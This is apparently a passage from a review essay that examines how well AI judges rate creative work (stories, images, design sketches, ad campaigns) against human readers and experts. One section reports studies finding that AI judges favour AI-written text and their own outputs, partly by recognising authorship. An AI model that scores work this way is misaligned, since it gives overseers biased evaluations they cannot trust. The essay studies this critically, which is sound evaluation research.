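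General-purpose AI judges may judge by a standard that no group of people shares. None of the nine ready-made systems that Zhu and colleagues tested agreed with the designers' majority more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, against a ceiling of 74% for a single designer. The six language models among the nine were all open-weight, so stronger commercial models may do better. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), which compared how strongly pairs of images expressed a value, found that AI judges agreed with one another 74% of the time and people only 54%. The human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, and the AI majority in 5. Someone who polls three AI judges could therefore get a unanimous preference between two posters that her audience would rate about the same.

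The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used free model from 2022 that rates images from 1 to 10, has a general-sounding name but reflects a particular taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced its training data to three sources. The largest set of ratings came from an English-language photography contest site between 2002 and 2012. Another came from 294 AI enthusiasts, with the 50 most active supplying 87% of the ratings, and the last came from 18 volunteers. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded the organisation behind the model, said in a video that he gave the three sets equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste".

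Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on some 330,000 artworks. It scored 208 of 214 street scenes by Édouard Cortès at 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality, and one of 762 works by Picasso. Of nearly 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached the threshold, and none of those came from its African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Part of the reason may be that many museum images show objects, while the predictor was trained mostly on photographs entered in contests. The contest data had about 210 votes per image, and its compilers noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the predictor was trained only on the average scores.

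### Rubrics that name their community

A score can represent a particular group openly if its makers first ask the group what it wants. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, working with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered two objects from its own culture, such as a guide cane, a Mridangam drum or a Kerala racing boat. In hour-long workshops, participants looked at a series of images, said whether each could represent the object to the public and why, and listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned the results into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. For instance, a guide cane must have white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

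They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. Some of its other rubrics were reasonable, including the one for a Kerala saree.

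Some of the participants' criteria were choices about how they wanted to be seen. Braille notetakers come with either braille or ordinary typing keyboards, so images showing either are accurate. The blind participants consistently preferred images with braille keys, partly because these suited their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. A model with more information about these devices could have listed both kinds of keyboard, but it would have had no basis for choosing between them for the participants.

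Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers left the most contested criteria out of the rubrics. For example, participants couldn't agree whether a cane with red reflective tape was a proper representation, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this approach risks reproducing the dominant view within each community. It does at least leave a record of the decision, which an overseer can inspect and reverse.

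Applying the rubrics automatically was harder than writing them. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of a member of the research team on 78% to 88% of new images, depending on the object. But image generators drew most of the objects so badly that rejecting every image would have matched the researcher's verdicts more often for four of the six objects. No image of the racing boat met its rubric, but GPT-4o passed 17%. It was right about whether a cane was white 98% of the time, but about whether braille cells were valid only 39% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably judge such details better, but whether the red tape matters would still be for people who use canes to decide.

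## Short stories: AI judges compared with readers

Johnson and colleagues asked small groups of people what they valued and turned the answers into criteria. LitBench, a test of AI judges of fiction, instead uses the votes of a large online readership, with no stated criteria. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise, others answer it with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues used these votes to build 43,827 pairs of stories for training judges and 2,480 for testing them. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

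### How votes became labels

Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team deleted pairs until shorter stories won just as often. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They used stories from before 2023 for training and later ones, including those from 2023, for testing.

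These controls mattered. When the team trained small judges on larger but less filtered collections, accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65% without the timing rule and 70% without the length correction. The judge trained on uncorrected lengths usually picked the longer story.

The labels are still noisy. A story with 14 votes can count as better than one with 10, but if 24 readers voted by tossing coins, they would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Fein and colleagues don't report how often an individual reader prefers the more popular story, so a score of 75% could be close to the human ceiling or well short of it.

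The votes also reflect the taste of one forum, so an editor who likes quiet first-person stories would need different labels. When the team read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. In a statistical analysis, stories with self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue tended to win, while those with sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building tended to lose.

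### Accuracy on Reddit's preferences

Among judges with no training on LitBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the votes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and small open models scored between 58% and 66%. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used the one that worked best for each model family on a sample of training pairs. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Some of these judges may therefore have been predicting popularity, and someone who asks which story is better could get lower agreement.

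Reward models trained on LitBench reached 78%, although they were far smaller than Claude. Much of what they learned seems to be specific to the forum. The best LitBench model scored between 47% and 54% on four of five other collections of writing, and 67% on the fifth. These collections consisted largely of AI-generated text and edited drafts. A publisher could not assume that the model would work on another kind of manuscript.

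The trained judges did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. A version that answered only "A" or "B" scored 78%, while one that wrote a rationale first scored 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise when judging literary quality. A simpler possibility is that the second version may have learned to imitate a weaker judge's reasoning, since its training rationales came from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% itself.

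*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. Li and colleagues trained judges to write critiques and rewarded them for covering the points that human critics had made. On LitBench, a judge trained with this reward scored 69.6%, against 67.2% for the same judge without it. The human critiques were of chatbot answers rather than stories, so the gain is only indirect evidence. Even when judges reached the correct verdict on chatbot answers, their critiques sometimes disagreed substantially with the human critic's main argument, in 26% of cases without the reward and 17% with it. An overseer therefore has reason to check a judge's critique before sending it to the writer, even if the judge usually picks the right story.

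Fein and colleagues then tested their reward model on new stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with the reward model, and showed people the top and bottom story for each prompt. The 46 participants preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is better than chance, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. This may be partly because the top and bottom of a long ranking tend to include the stories the judge has misjudged most. Fein and colleagues' 2025 preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. Good agreement with readers about stories by hobby writers was thus a poor guide to how well a judge could choose among one model's stories, which is the choice a developer would want it to make.

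### Newer judges and stricter tests

More recent results on LitBench are no higher, but they come from small models. Li and colleagues tested six open reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which scored 57% to 70%. Their own best judge reached 69.6%, even though its training data included LitBench pairs. These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. A high score from one of them would also be harder to interpret, because the test stories and their votes have been public for years and may be in that model's training data.

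*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI judges picked the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and a small model that the team trained for the task reached 75%. Guessing would score 25%, so 66.3% is a better result than it looks beside LitBench's 73% on pairs. If the three rejected stories are equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula converts it to about 86% on pairs. However, four AI models ranked most of the candidates before people verified the result, which probably made the labels easier for other AI models to match. Two older reward models scored below 20%, which is worse than guessing.

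Results on *WritingPreferenceBench* are much less favourable. Its texts are free of grammatical and factual errors, and those in each pair are about the same length, so a judge can't score well by spotting mistakes or comparing lengths. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 14 general-purpose AI judges averaged 53.9% on it and reward models 58.2%. Models that were better at reasoning were hardly any better at this task (correlation 0.08).

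The quality of the labels could explain some of this. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours on a common rubric, and the organisers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. Unless someone declares a tie, two of the three will always agree. The organisers also required a minimum gap in scores, which is a more useful filter. Even so, the benchmark gives good reason to suspect that AI judges succeed in other tests partly because some of the texts have visible faults, much as designers agreed about landing pages mainly when some of the pages were poor.

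### Two hundred stories and a judge that gave nearly all of them full marks

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected scores rather than pairwise preferences, which don't show how a judge uses a rating scale. They took 100 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five models write 20 each: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. People and an AI judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, without being told which stories were human-written. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had matched human preferences fairly well in Norman and colleagues' tests. It scored one criterion at a time so that its assessment of a story's fluency, for example, would not affect its score for originality.

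The table gives the average scores on five of the criteria.

| Criterion | People, human stories | People, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

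People scored the two groups of stories about equally on most criteria, and the AI stories were clearly ahead only on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven criteria. On six of them, including creativity, it gave every AI story exactly 5.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The creativity scores are weak evidence for this, because the judge's gap of 0.10 is no larger than the readers' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap is statistically significant only because its scores hardly vary, although if they are bunched at the limit of the scale, they could understate its preference. The novelty scores are better evidence, since the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15.

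The AI judge's higher scores may be partly due to its instructions. People used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", whereas the judge's prompt defined 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A judge following that prompt literally could give a mediocre story a 5 for surprise because it has one clear twist.

The human ratings also have weaknesses. The 115 raters ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in either language, and Gemini 3 Pro had produced the Italian versions of the human stories. Readers of those versions were judging a human plot in an AI's prose, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

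### How much noise could explain

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human stories as readers did. Kendall's correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. They take this as evidence that the judge and the readers mean different things by creativity. But noisy measurements lower a correlation even when the underlying judgements match. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the formula in 1904:

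observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the readers)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Tutone and colleagues give no figure for their readers, but a similar experiment allows an estimate. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had five lay readers rate each story and found reliabilities between 0.43 and 0.71, depending on the question. If those figures describe the five readers' combined ratings, the standard correction for panel size lowers them to between 0.25 and 0.52 for 2.2 readers. The judge scored everything three times with little randomness, so this estimate assumes its reliability is 0.9. The multiplier is then between √(0.9 × 0.25) = 0.47 and √(0.9 × 0.52) = 0.68.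 Even a judge that perfectly tracked the average reader's taste would therefore show a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7.

Spearman's formula applies to Pearson correlations, so the Kendall correlation of 0.23 has to be converted first. For bell-shaped data, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35, and dividing that by the multiplier gives a true correlation between 0.52 and 0.75. These figures are rough, because the judge's scores are far from bell-shaped and the reliabilities are taken from elsewhere, but they are high enough to undermine the claim that the judge can't recognise what readers find creative.

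Saturation lowers the creativity figure further. An average of 4.90 could come from giving 90 of the 100 human stories a 5 and the other ten a 4. Even if those ten were the readers' ten least favourite, and the readers' ratings contained no noise or ties, Kendall's correlation would be only 0.43, because the judge's scores don't rank the other 90 against each other. The observed correlation of 0.23 is more than half of that.

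The result for surprise holds after both corrections. A correlation near zero stays near zero when divided by 0.47. With 100 stories, chance could have moved the figure by about 0.13 either way, so the true correlation could be 0.3 or even 0.45, but not strong. The judge's own ratings are consistent with this. Its scores for creativity were most closely related to elaboration and had no detectable relation to surprise, whereas readers' scores for creativity were closely related to novelty, originality and surprise.

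AI ratings do seem to correlate more strongly with human ratings when the human raters agree with one another. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study of psychological depth in which people agreed well (an alpha of 0.72). The correlation between AI and human ratings was 0.51 on average and 0.68 for empathy.

These corrections matter for judging what the model can do, but they don't make the scores useful for choosing stories. If a judge gives nearly all of 200 stories a 5, an overseer learns almost nothing about which to publish. She would do better to ask the judge to compare pairs of stories, as Landesberg's results on chatbot answers suggest, or to use a finer scale with examples of weak, average and outstanding stories.

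### Why a judge might favour AI writing

Self-preference in the narrow sense is a judge's bias towards its own work. Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories that Tutone and colleagues used, so its preference must come from something that AI writers have in common.

One possible reason AI judges differ from readers is that they tend to be more generous than people to text they find easy to predict, and AI prose is usually predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether the training that makes a model write this way also makes it prefer such writing, by following the open model family OLMo-2 through successive stages of training. The models' stories became more predictable, but their preferences as judges barely shifted toward predictable text. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every version with further training failed a simple competence check that the base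 models had passed. Anyone overseeing an AI judge can run a similar check by scrambling the sentences of a good story and seeing whether the judge still calls it creative.

AI judges may also favour AI writing because they recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined AI judges of medical answers and computer code. Some bias remained even among the texts that a judge found most predictable, and it was much stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that these models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Removing the author's name therefore doesn't guarantee a blind assessment, since an AI judge could still recognise AI writing and favour it.

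Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A model that can't solve a problem tends to approve its own wrong answer, but it may be just as likely to approve a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used such models for comparison, which removed 99% of the measured bias on a set of mathematics problems. On a multiple-choice test, however, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

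Recent models show little bias towards their own developers' models when they judge against fixed answers. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), where three models checked answers to puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol favoured their own developers' models by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no such bias. But when Opus 4.8 had only fragmentary reference answers, its bias rose to 1.4 points. That is still small, but a judge of fiction has no reference answer at all, so the puzzle results offer limited reassurance.

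The closest evidence on stories comes from Xia and colleagues, who found that existing AI judges did much worse when a human had written the preferred story than when AI had written all the candidates. The human stories came from a Reddit collection that is several years old, so the judges may have been reacting to rough prose as well as to authorship. A competition that accepts both kinds of entry should test for this bias, for example by checking which stories its judge puts through when readers rate the human and AI stories equally.

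### Expert readers and lay readers

Whether an AI judge is wrong to prefer AI stories depends on which readers it is compared with. Ismayilzada and colleagues had 60 people and 60 models write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three kinds of judge rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
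| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The AI judges' scores (from versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) showed the same preference as the lay readers' scores, but more strongly. Vocabulary explains part of this, since both groups gave higher scores to stories with a larger number of distinct words, and the AI stories had more of them. The experts gave higher scores to stories whose content differed from that of the other stories written for the same three words.

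The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, so the word "experts" somewhat overstates their qualifications. They each rated all 431 stories, while the 96 lay readers rated about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the AI stories, which someone reading the whole set would notice but someone reading 14 stories might not. The apparent difference in expertise could therefore be partly a difference in exposure, which is what Hume had in mind when he asked critics to compare works. An AI judge that scores stories one at a time also can't see repetition across them, so it may give high marks to forty competition entries with nearly the same opening.

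Other experiments with newer models find a similar division. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers picked the AI story as the more enjoyable of two in 67% of their choices. Whether they enjoyed a story they considered kitschier depended on how the experimenters had defined kitsch. Among readers who found the AI story kitschier, only 29% also enjoyed it more if they had been told that kitsch is bad art, compared with 80% if the definition emphasised fluency. Readers can evidently count the same smoothness for or against a story.

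In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had writers from graduate creative-writing programmes compete with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, 28 expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from a prompt. After further training on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges favoured the AI writing in both conditions. The experts therefore objected mainly to the models' default style, and most of their objection disappeared when that style changed.

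The readers in the Bologna and London study fall between these groups, with almost no preference on creativity. The human stories in that study came from people who write for pleasure, while Ismayilzada and colleagues recruited paid participants from the general public. That difference alone could have made the human stories more competitive. A publisher of popular fiction might reasonably calibrate an AI judge on lay readers, but a literary magazine that did the same would risk filling its shortlist with work its editors find stale.

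### Liking a work and believing that a person made it

Human panels are biased against work they believe was made by AI, and this bias is harder to remove than a preference for long words. In earlier experiments, people liked the same painting or piece of music less when a label attributed it to AI. Panels that test AI judges usually see no labels, but their members can still guess which stories AI wrote.

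Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether pictures were human work. Of the 50 pictures, 26 were made by AI. The median participant got 60% right. Participants also named a favourite picture. Of the 9,152 who had judged their favourite's authorship, 76.6% called it human-made, while other participants said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After controlling for the person and the picture, a favourite was 22.1 percentage points more likely to be called human-made. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about equally strong for AI and human work.

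Among the participants most negative about AI art, 47% still chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of participants had a favourite that was an AI picture they believed a person had made.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed who had written each. Each extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that the reader guessed "human". Yet readers rated the AI poems higher overall. The rating gap between poems readers believed were human and those they believed were AI was about as large as the effect of telling people who the author was.

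People may enjoy a work more when they believe a person made it, or they may reason that anything so moving must have a human author. Sensing an intention in the work might raise both judgements, or readers might want to give consistent answers. The order of the questions alone can't explain the link between enjoyment and belief in a human author, because participants in the picture test named their favourite after judging authorship, whereas the poetry readers gave their ratings first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't completely separate these explanations.

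The two experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote a story 94% of the time, compared with 81% for lay readers and 71% for AI judges. The experts may have given AI stories lower scores because the stories were repetitive, or partly because they could tell that AI wrote them. Lay readers could usually tell too but still preferred the AI stories, so suspecting that AI wrote a story doesn't always lower its score.

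The organisers of a reference panel can ask readers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each story after rating it, then check whether the AI judge agrees with them less on stories they attribute to AI. But adjusting the ratings for these guesses would be a mistake, because it would remove real differences in quality if readers attribute good stories to humans. A cleaner method is to give readers the same story with a randomly assigned "human" or "AI" label and measure how much the label changes their scores. The organisers would then know how much of a disagreement between the panel and the judge could come from beliefs about authorship.

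## Engineering sketches and advertising ideas: AI judges matched to expert panels

An organiser who wants an AI judge to apply a particular panel's standards can give it examples of work the panel has already rated. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Judges in Design*, did this with early engineering sketches. On some criteria, their best AI judges matched the experts about as closely as the experts matched each other. This is some of the strongest evidence for relying on an AI judge, because the team tested the match in several ways instead of reporting a single agreement rate.

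### Learning from nine rated sketches

The main test used 934 sketches of milk-frothing devices. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 on uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The experts had graduate degrees or graduate coursework in a field related to engineering design. The novices had trained on sketches that experts had picked out as, for example, highly creative or highly uncreative.

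Edwards and colleagues set aside 50 sketches on which the experts' ratings matched. For each criterion, they chose nine of these as examples, with ratings spread evenly over the scale. The judge's prompt explained the design task, the criterion and the scale, then described the nine designs in words and gave the experts' rating for each. It then presented a new sketch and a transcript of the notes written on it. The model had to describe the new design and justify a rating before giving a number. The team did not retrain the model, so it could learn only from the examples in its prompt. They ran the test three times with different examples, each time on about 875 other sketches.

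The researchers compared five AI judges. One received the new sketch but no examples, and another received examples but only the transcript of the new sketch. The other three received everything and differed only in the underlying model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 or o3. Both o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. A smaller test used 143 sketches of phone holders, which three experts had rated.

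### Six ways to compare a judge with an expert

Edwards and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises a three-point disagreement more than a one-point one, and with a similar coefficient. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's rating and the expert's, and checked whether the judge rated higher or lower on average and how much the differences varied. For the third test, they calculated the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the expert's.

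The team also compared the judge's top choices with the expert's. If each picks ten sketches and five appear on both lists, the two lists contain 15 different sketches, and the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The team calculated this overlap for the top 5%, the top 10% and so on, and summarised the results in one figure.

The remaining two tests are easy to confuse. A difference test checks whether chance could explain the gap between two raters' average scores. A judge can pass it because the sample is small. Suppose a judge rates ten sketches one point higher than the expert on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of two points. The standard error of the average difference is 2/√10, or about 0.63, so the one-point gap is not statistically significant, even though the judge may still be rating sketches a point too high on average.

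An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the judge matches the experts. The researcher first sets the largest gap that would not matter, and the judge passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. Edwards and colleagues set this limit at one point because the experts' ratings differed from each other by 1.08 points on average. In the example of ten sketches, the plausible range for the true gap is about −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the judge fails because the gap could be larger than one point.

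With hundreds of sketches, the difference test becomes too strict. The two experts' average creativity ratings differed by only 0.20 points, but the difference was statistically significant, so neither expert would have passed as a substitute for the other. The equivalence test handles this better, but it compares only average ratings, not ratings of individual sketches. The o3 judge's creativity ratings averaged 0.36 points higher than Expert 2's and passed easily. But even without the most extreme 5%, its ratings of individual sketches ranged from about 3.0 points above the expert's to 2.3 below. One novice passed even though their creativity ratings were unrelated to Expert 1's (a correlation of −0.02). A judge that gave every sketch the same rating, the whole number nearest the expert's average, would also pass.

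The six tests include nine checks, because some tests have more than one part. On seven of the checks, a judge passed if its figure was no more than 20% worse than the one for the two experts compared with each other. The novice whose ratings had no relation to Expert 1's passed three of the nine, including the overlap of top choices, where the novice scored 0.56 and the two experts scored 0.58. So passing three checks is no evidence that a judge can tell good sketches from bad ones.

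### Where the judge matched the experts

An earlier version of the paper, by Edwards and colleagues (2025), gives detailed figures for the o1 judge. The table shows its first run.

| Criterion | Kappa, the two experts | Kappa, judge and Expert 1 | Kappa, judge and Expert 2 | Checks passed (Expert 1, Expert 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 8, 9 |
| Drawing quality | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 8, 8 |
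| Creativity | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 5, 7 |
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 4, 3 |

On uniqueness, the experts agreed fairly well with each other, and the judge agreed with each of them almost as well. The novices' kappas with the experts ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, so the judge did about as well as a trained person.

The number of checks passed is a poor guide on the other criteria, because it depends on how well the experts agreed with each other. The judge agreed with Expert 1 much more about usefulness than about creativity, yet passed fewer checks on usefulness. The experts agreed so little about creativity that a judge could pass without agreeing much with either of them. The experts agreed most about usefulness, but the judges did worst on it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by specialised rules of thumb that a few examples can't convey. If so, an AI judge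 can miss a clear standard that experts share.

The 2025 version reports that the o1 judge matched or exceeded most of the trained novices in all six comparisons for uniqueness and creativity, and in five of six for drawing quality and usefulness. The team ran the judge three times and compared each run with both experts. These comparisons count checks passed, so on usefulness the judge often equalled most of the novices by passing three or four checks out of nine. The 2026 version, which adds the o3 judge, makes a more cautious claim about usefulness. The best judge beat all three novices when Expert 1 was the reference, but only one when Expert 2 was.

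The o3 judge's ratings of creativity and drawing quality were closer to Expert 2's than Expert 1's were. Noise in both experts' ratings lowers their agreement with each other, so this doesn't show that the o3 judge is better than an expert.

### What the examples taught

The same two experts rated the nine examples and the test sketches. The judge had not seen the test sketches before, so it could not have memorised the answers. The result shows that it could follow these experts' standards, but not that it would agree with other experts or that people would buy the milk frothers it rated highly. Following the two experts' standards may be enough for an overseer who trusts them and has a thousand sketches to sort.

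Much of the examples' benefit came from showing GPT-4o how to use the scale. Without them, it rated uniqueness 1.33 points higher than Expert 1 on average. With the examples and the transcript, the gap shrank to 0.23 points and kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.42. But the rank correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.40, so the judge was no better at telling which sketches were more unusual. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the correlation to 0.52. An overseer who rejects everything rated below 4 therefore needs the examples, but a better model may help more if the goal is only to rank the sketches.

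Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, also found that adding a few examples to the prompt helped an off-the-shelf language model only slightly. Further training on experts' labels helped most. The models classified app updates by innovativeness and product reviews by the originality of their suggestions. The prompts already contained criteria that experts had checked, so there was probably less for the examples to add.

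In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), by contrast, models with added reasoning did no better than those without. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 72.5%. The models were generally worse at locating a design's flaws than at judging its appeal, which matters if the overseer plans to pass the criticism on to a designer.

The choice of expert also made a large difference. On the uniqueness of phone holders, the o3 judge passed an average of 8.3 of the nine checks against Expert 2 but only 3.3 against Expert 1. The agreement between Experts 1 and 2 determined the pass mark. Their kappa in the first run was 0.42, so a judge needed about 0.34 to pass. Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.66, which would have raised the pass mark to 0.53. Four of the five judges would then have failed against Expert 2, whereas none failed under the actual pass mark.

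An AI judge can also have a small average error and still overrate poor work. *TO-Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with four human reviewers of engineering designs, all using a scale from 1 to 5. For one set of designs, the most common combination was a 2 from the human and a 3 from the AI judge, which occurred in 31 of 200 comparisons. A judge that rates poor designs as average is of little use for filtering them out.

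Edwards and colleagues estimate that an expert paid $200 an hour would charge $833 to rate 1,000 sketches, and that using the o1 judge would save 78% of this. The estimate leaves out the cost of testing the judge. Testing it by having two experts rate 100 more sketches would cost about $167 at the same hourly rate, still leaving a saving of more than half.

### WPP's tests of its own judge

WPP, a large advertising group, has built the Creativity Evaluation Agent, an AI judge that scores a marketing idea on six frameworks in 15 to 25 seconds. WPP's own framework covers how sharply the idea defines the business problem, how boldly it breaks with convention, how well it fits the brand and audience, and how much growth and emotional response it is meant to produce. Other frameworks cover qualities such as surprise, variety and the use of cultural symbols.

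In WPP Research's *Evaluating the creativity of AI systems*, an AI judge's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.7 points when it ran on Google's Gemini 3, 1.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.2 with Gemini 2.5. The test used 20 campaign ideas, each with one score that WPP's creative professionals had agreed on under the company's own framework. WPP Research's *Creativity evaluation pod* describes that framework, which runs from 0 to 12. The errors are almost certainly on this scale, because the alternative is an average from 0 to 3, on which an error of 2.2 would be close to the worst possible.

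An error of 0.7 on a 12-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much the human scores for the 20 ideas varied. If the scores were spread evenly between 8 and 10, a judge that answered 9 every time would have an average error of only 0.5, lower than that of WPP's judge. But 0.7 would be a good result if the scores were spread evenly between 2 and 12, since the best constant answer would then be off by 2.5 points on average. WPP Research reports neither the spread of the human scores nor a rank correlation. It also chose Gemini 3 because that model did best on these 20 ideas, so the error on new ideas is likely to be somewhat higher.

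In WPP Research's case study, the judge scored four campaigns for a furniture company at the equivalent of 11.4, 11.1, 10.7 and 10.5 points out of 12 on WPP's framework. The gap between first and second place is about half the judge's average error. Unless the judge errs in the same direction on every idea, these scores aren't a reliable way to pick the best campaign. WPP Research says that human judgement remains essential when the scores are close.

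The other headline figure is a spread of about 0.21 points when the judge scores the same idea repeatedly on WPP's framework. It comes from five ideas for a drinks brand, each scored three times. The judge's scores are therefore fairly repeatable, at least on these ideas, but that doesn't show they are valid. The spread was about 0.8 for two other frameworks, so WPP left them out of the combined total.

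Three of the four frameworks still in the total have no reported test against human scores. For two of them, WPP Research had Gemini score 22 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, half with many votes and half with few, and used the scored stories as the judge's examples. Gemini also generated the examples for the third. Three quarters of the total therefore depends on standards that came largely from Gemini itself. The judge's written comments may still be useful, since an overseer can check each one against the campaign.

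Independent figures for marketing ideas are less encouraging. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 advertising and marketing professionals, who chose between AI-written ideas for 100 brands. Three AI judges compared the same pairs using three rubrics. The study ranked the 16 models that had written the ideas by the professionals' choices and by each judge's. The rank correlations between professionals and judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Changing only the rubric could halve a judge's correlation. On campaign ideas, Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation was 0.48 with a rubric based on a creative brief and 0.24 with one adapted from a general creativity test.

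Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace expert review. The figures don't quite establish this, because the professionals hardly distinguished between the models either. They would prefer the top model to the bottom one in only 61% of comparisons. Each model took part in roughly 460 comparisons for each type of task, so chance could easily have moved its win rate by two percentage points and changed its place in the ranking. Even a judge that shared the professionals' taste perfectly would not have reproduced such a ranking exactly. Because the study ranks models, it also doesn't show how often a judge would pick the same idea as a professional.

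### Verdicts checked against money and clicks

A company that develops products or buys advertising may care less about what experts think than about what customers do. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether AI judges could predict this, using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have known the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more.

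The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised by the close of fundraising, and it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Several other models had correlations above 0.60. The human forecasters, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, had correlations from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best of them ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly.

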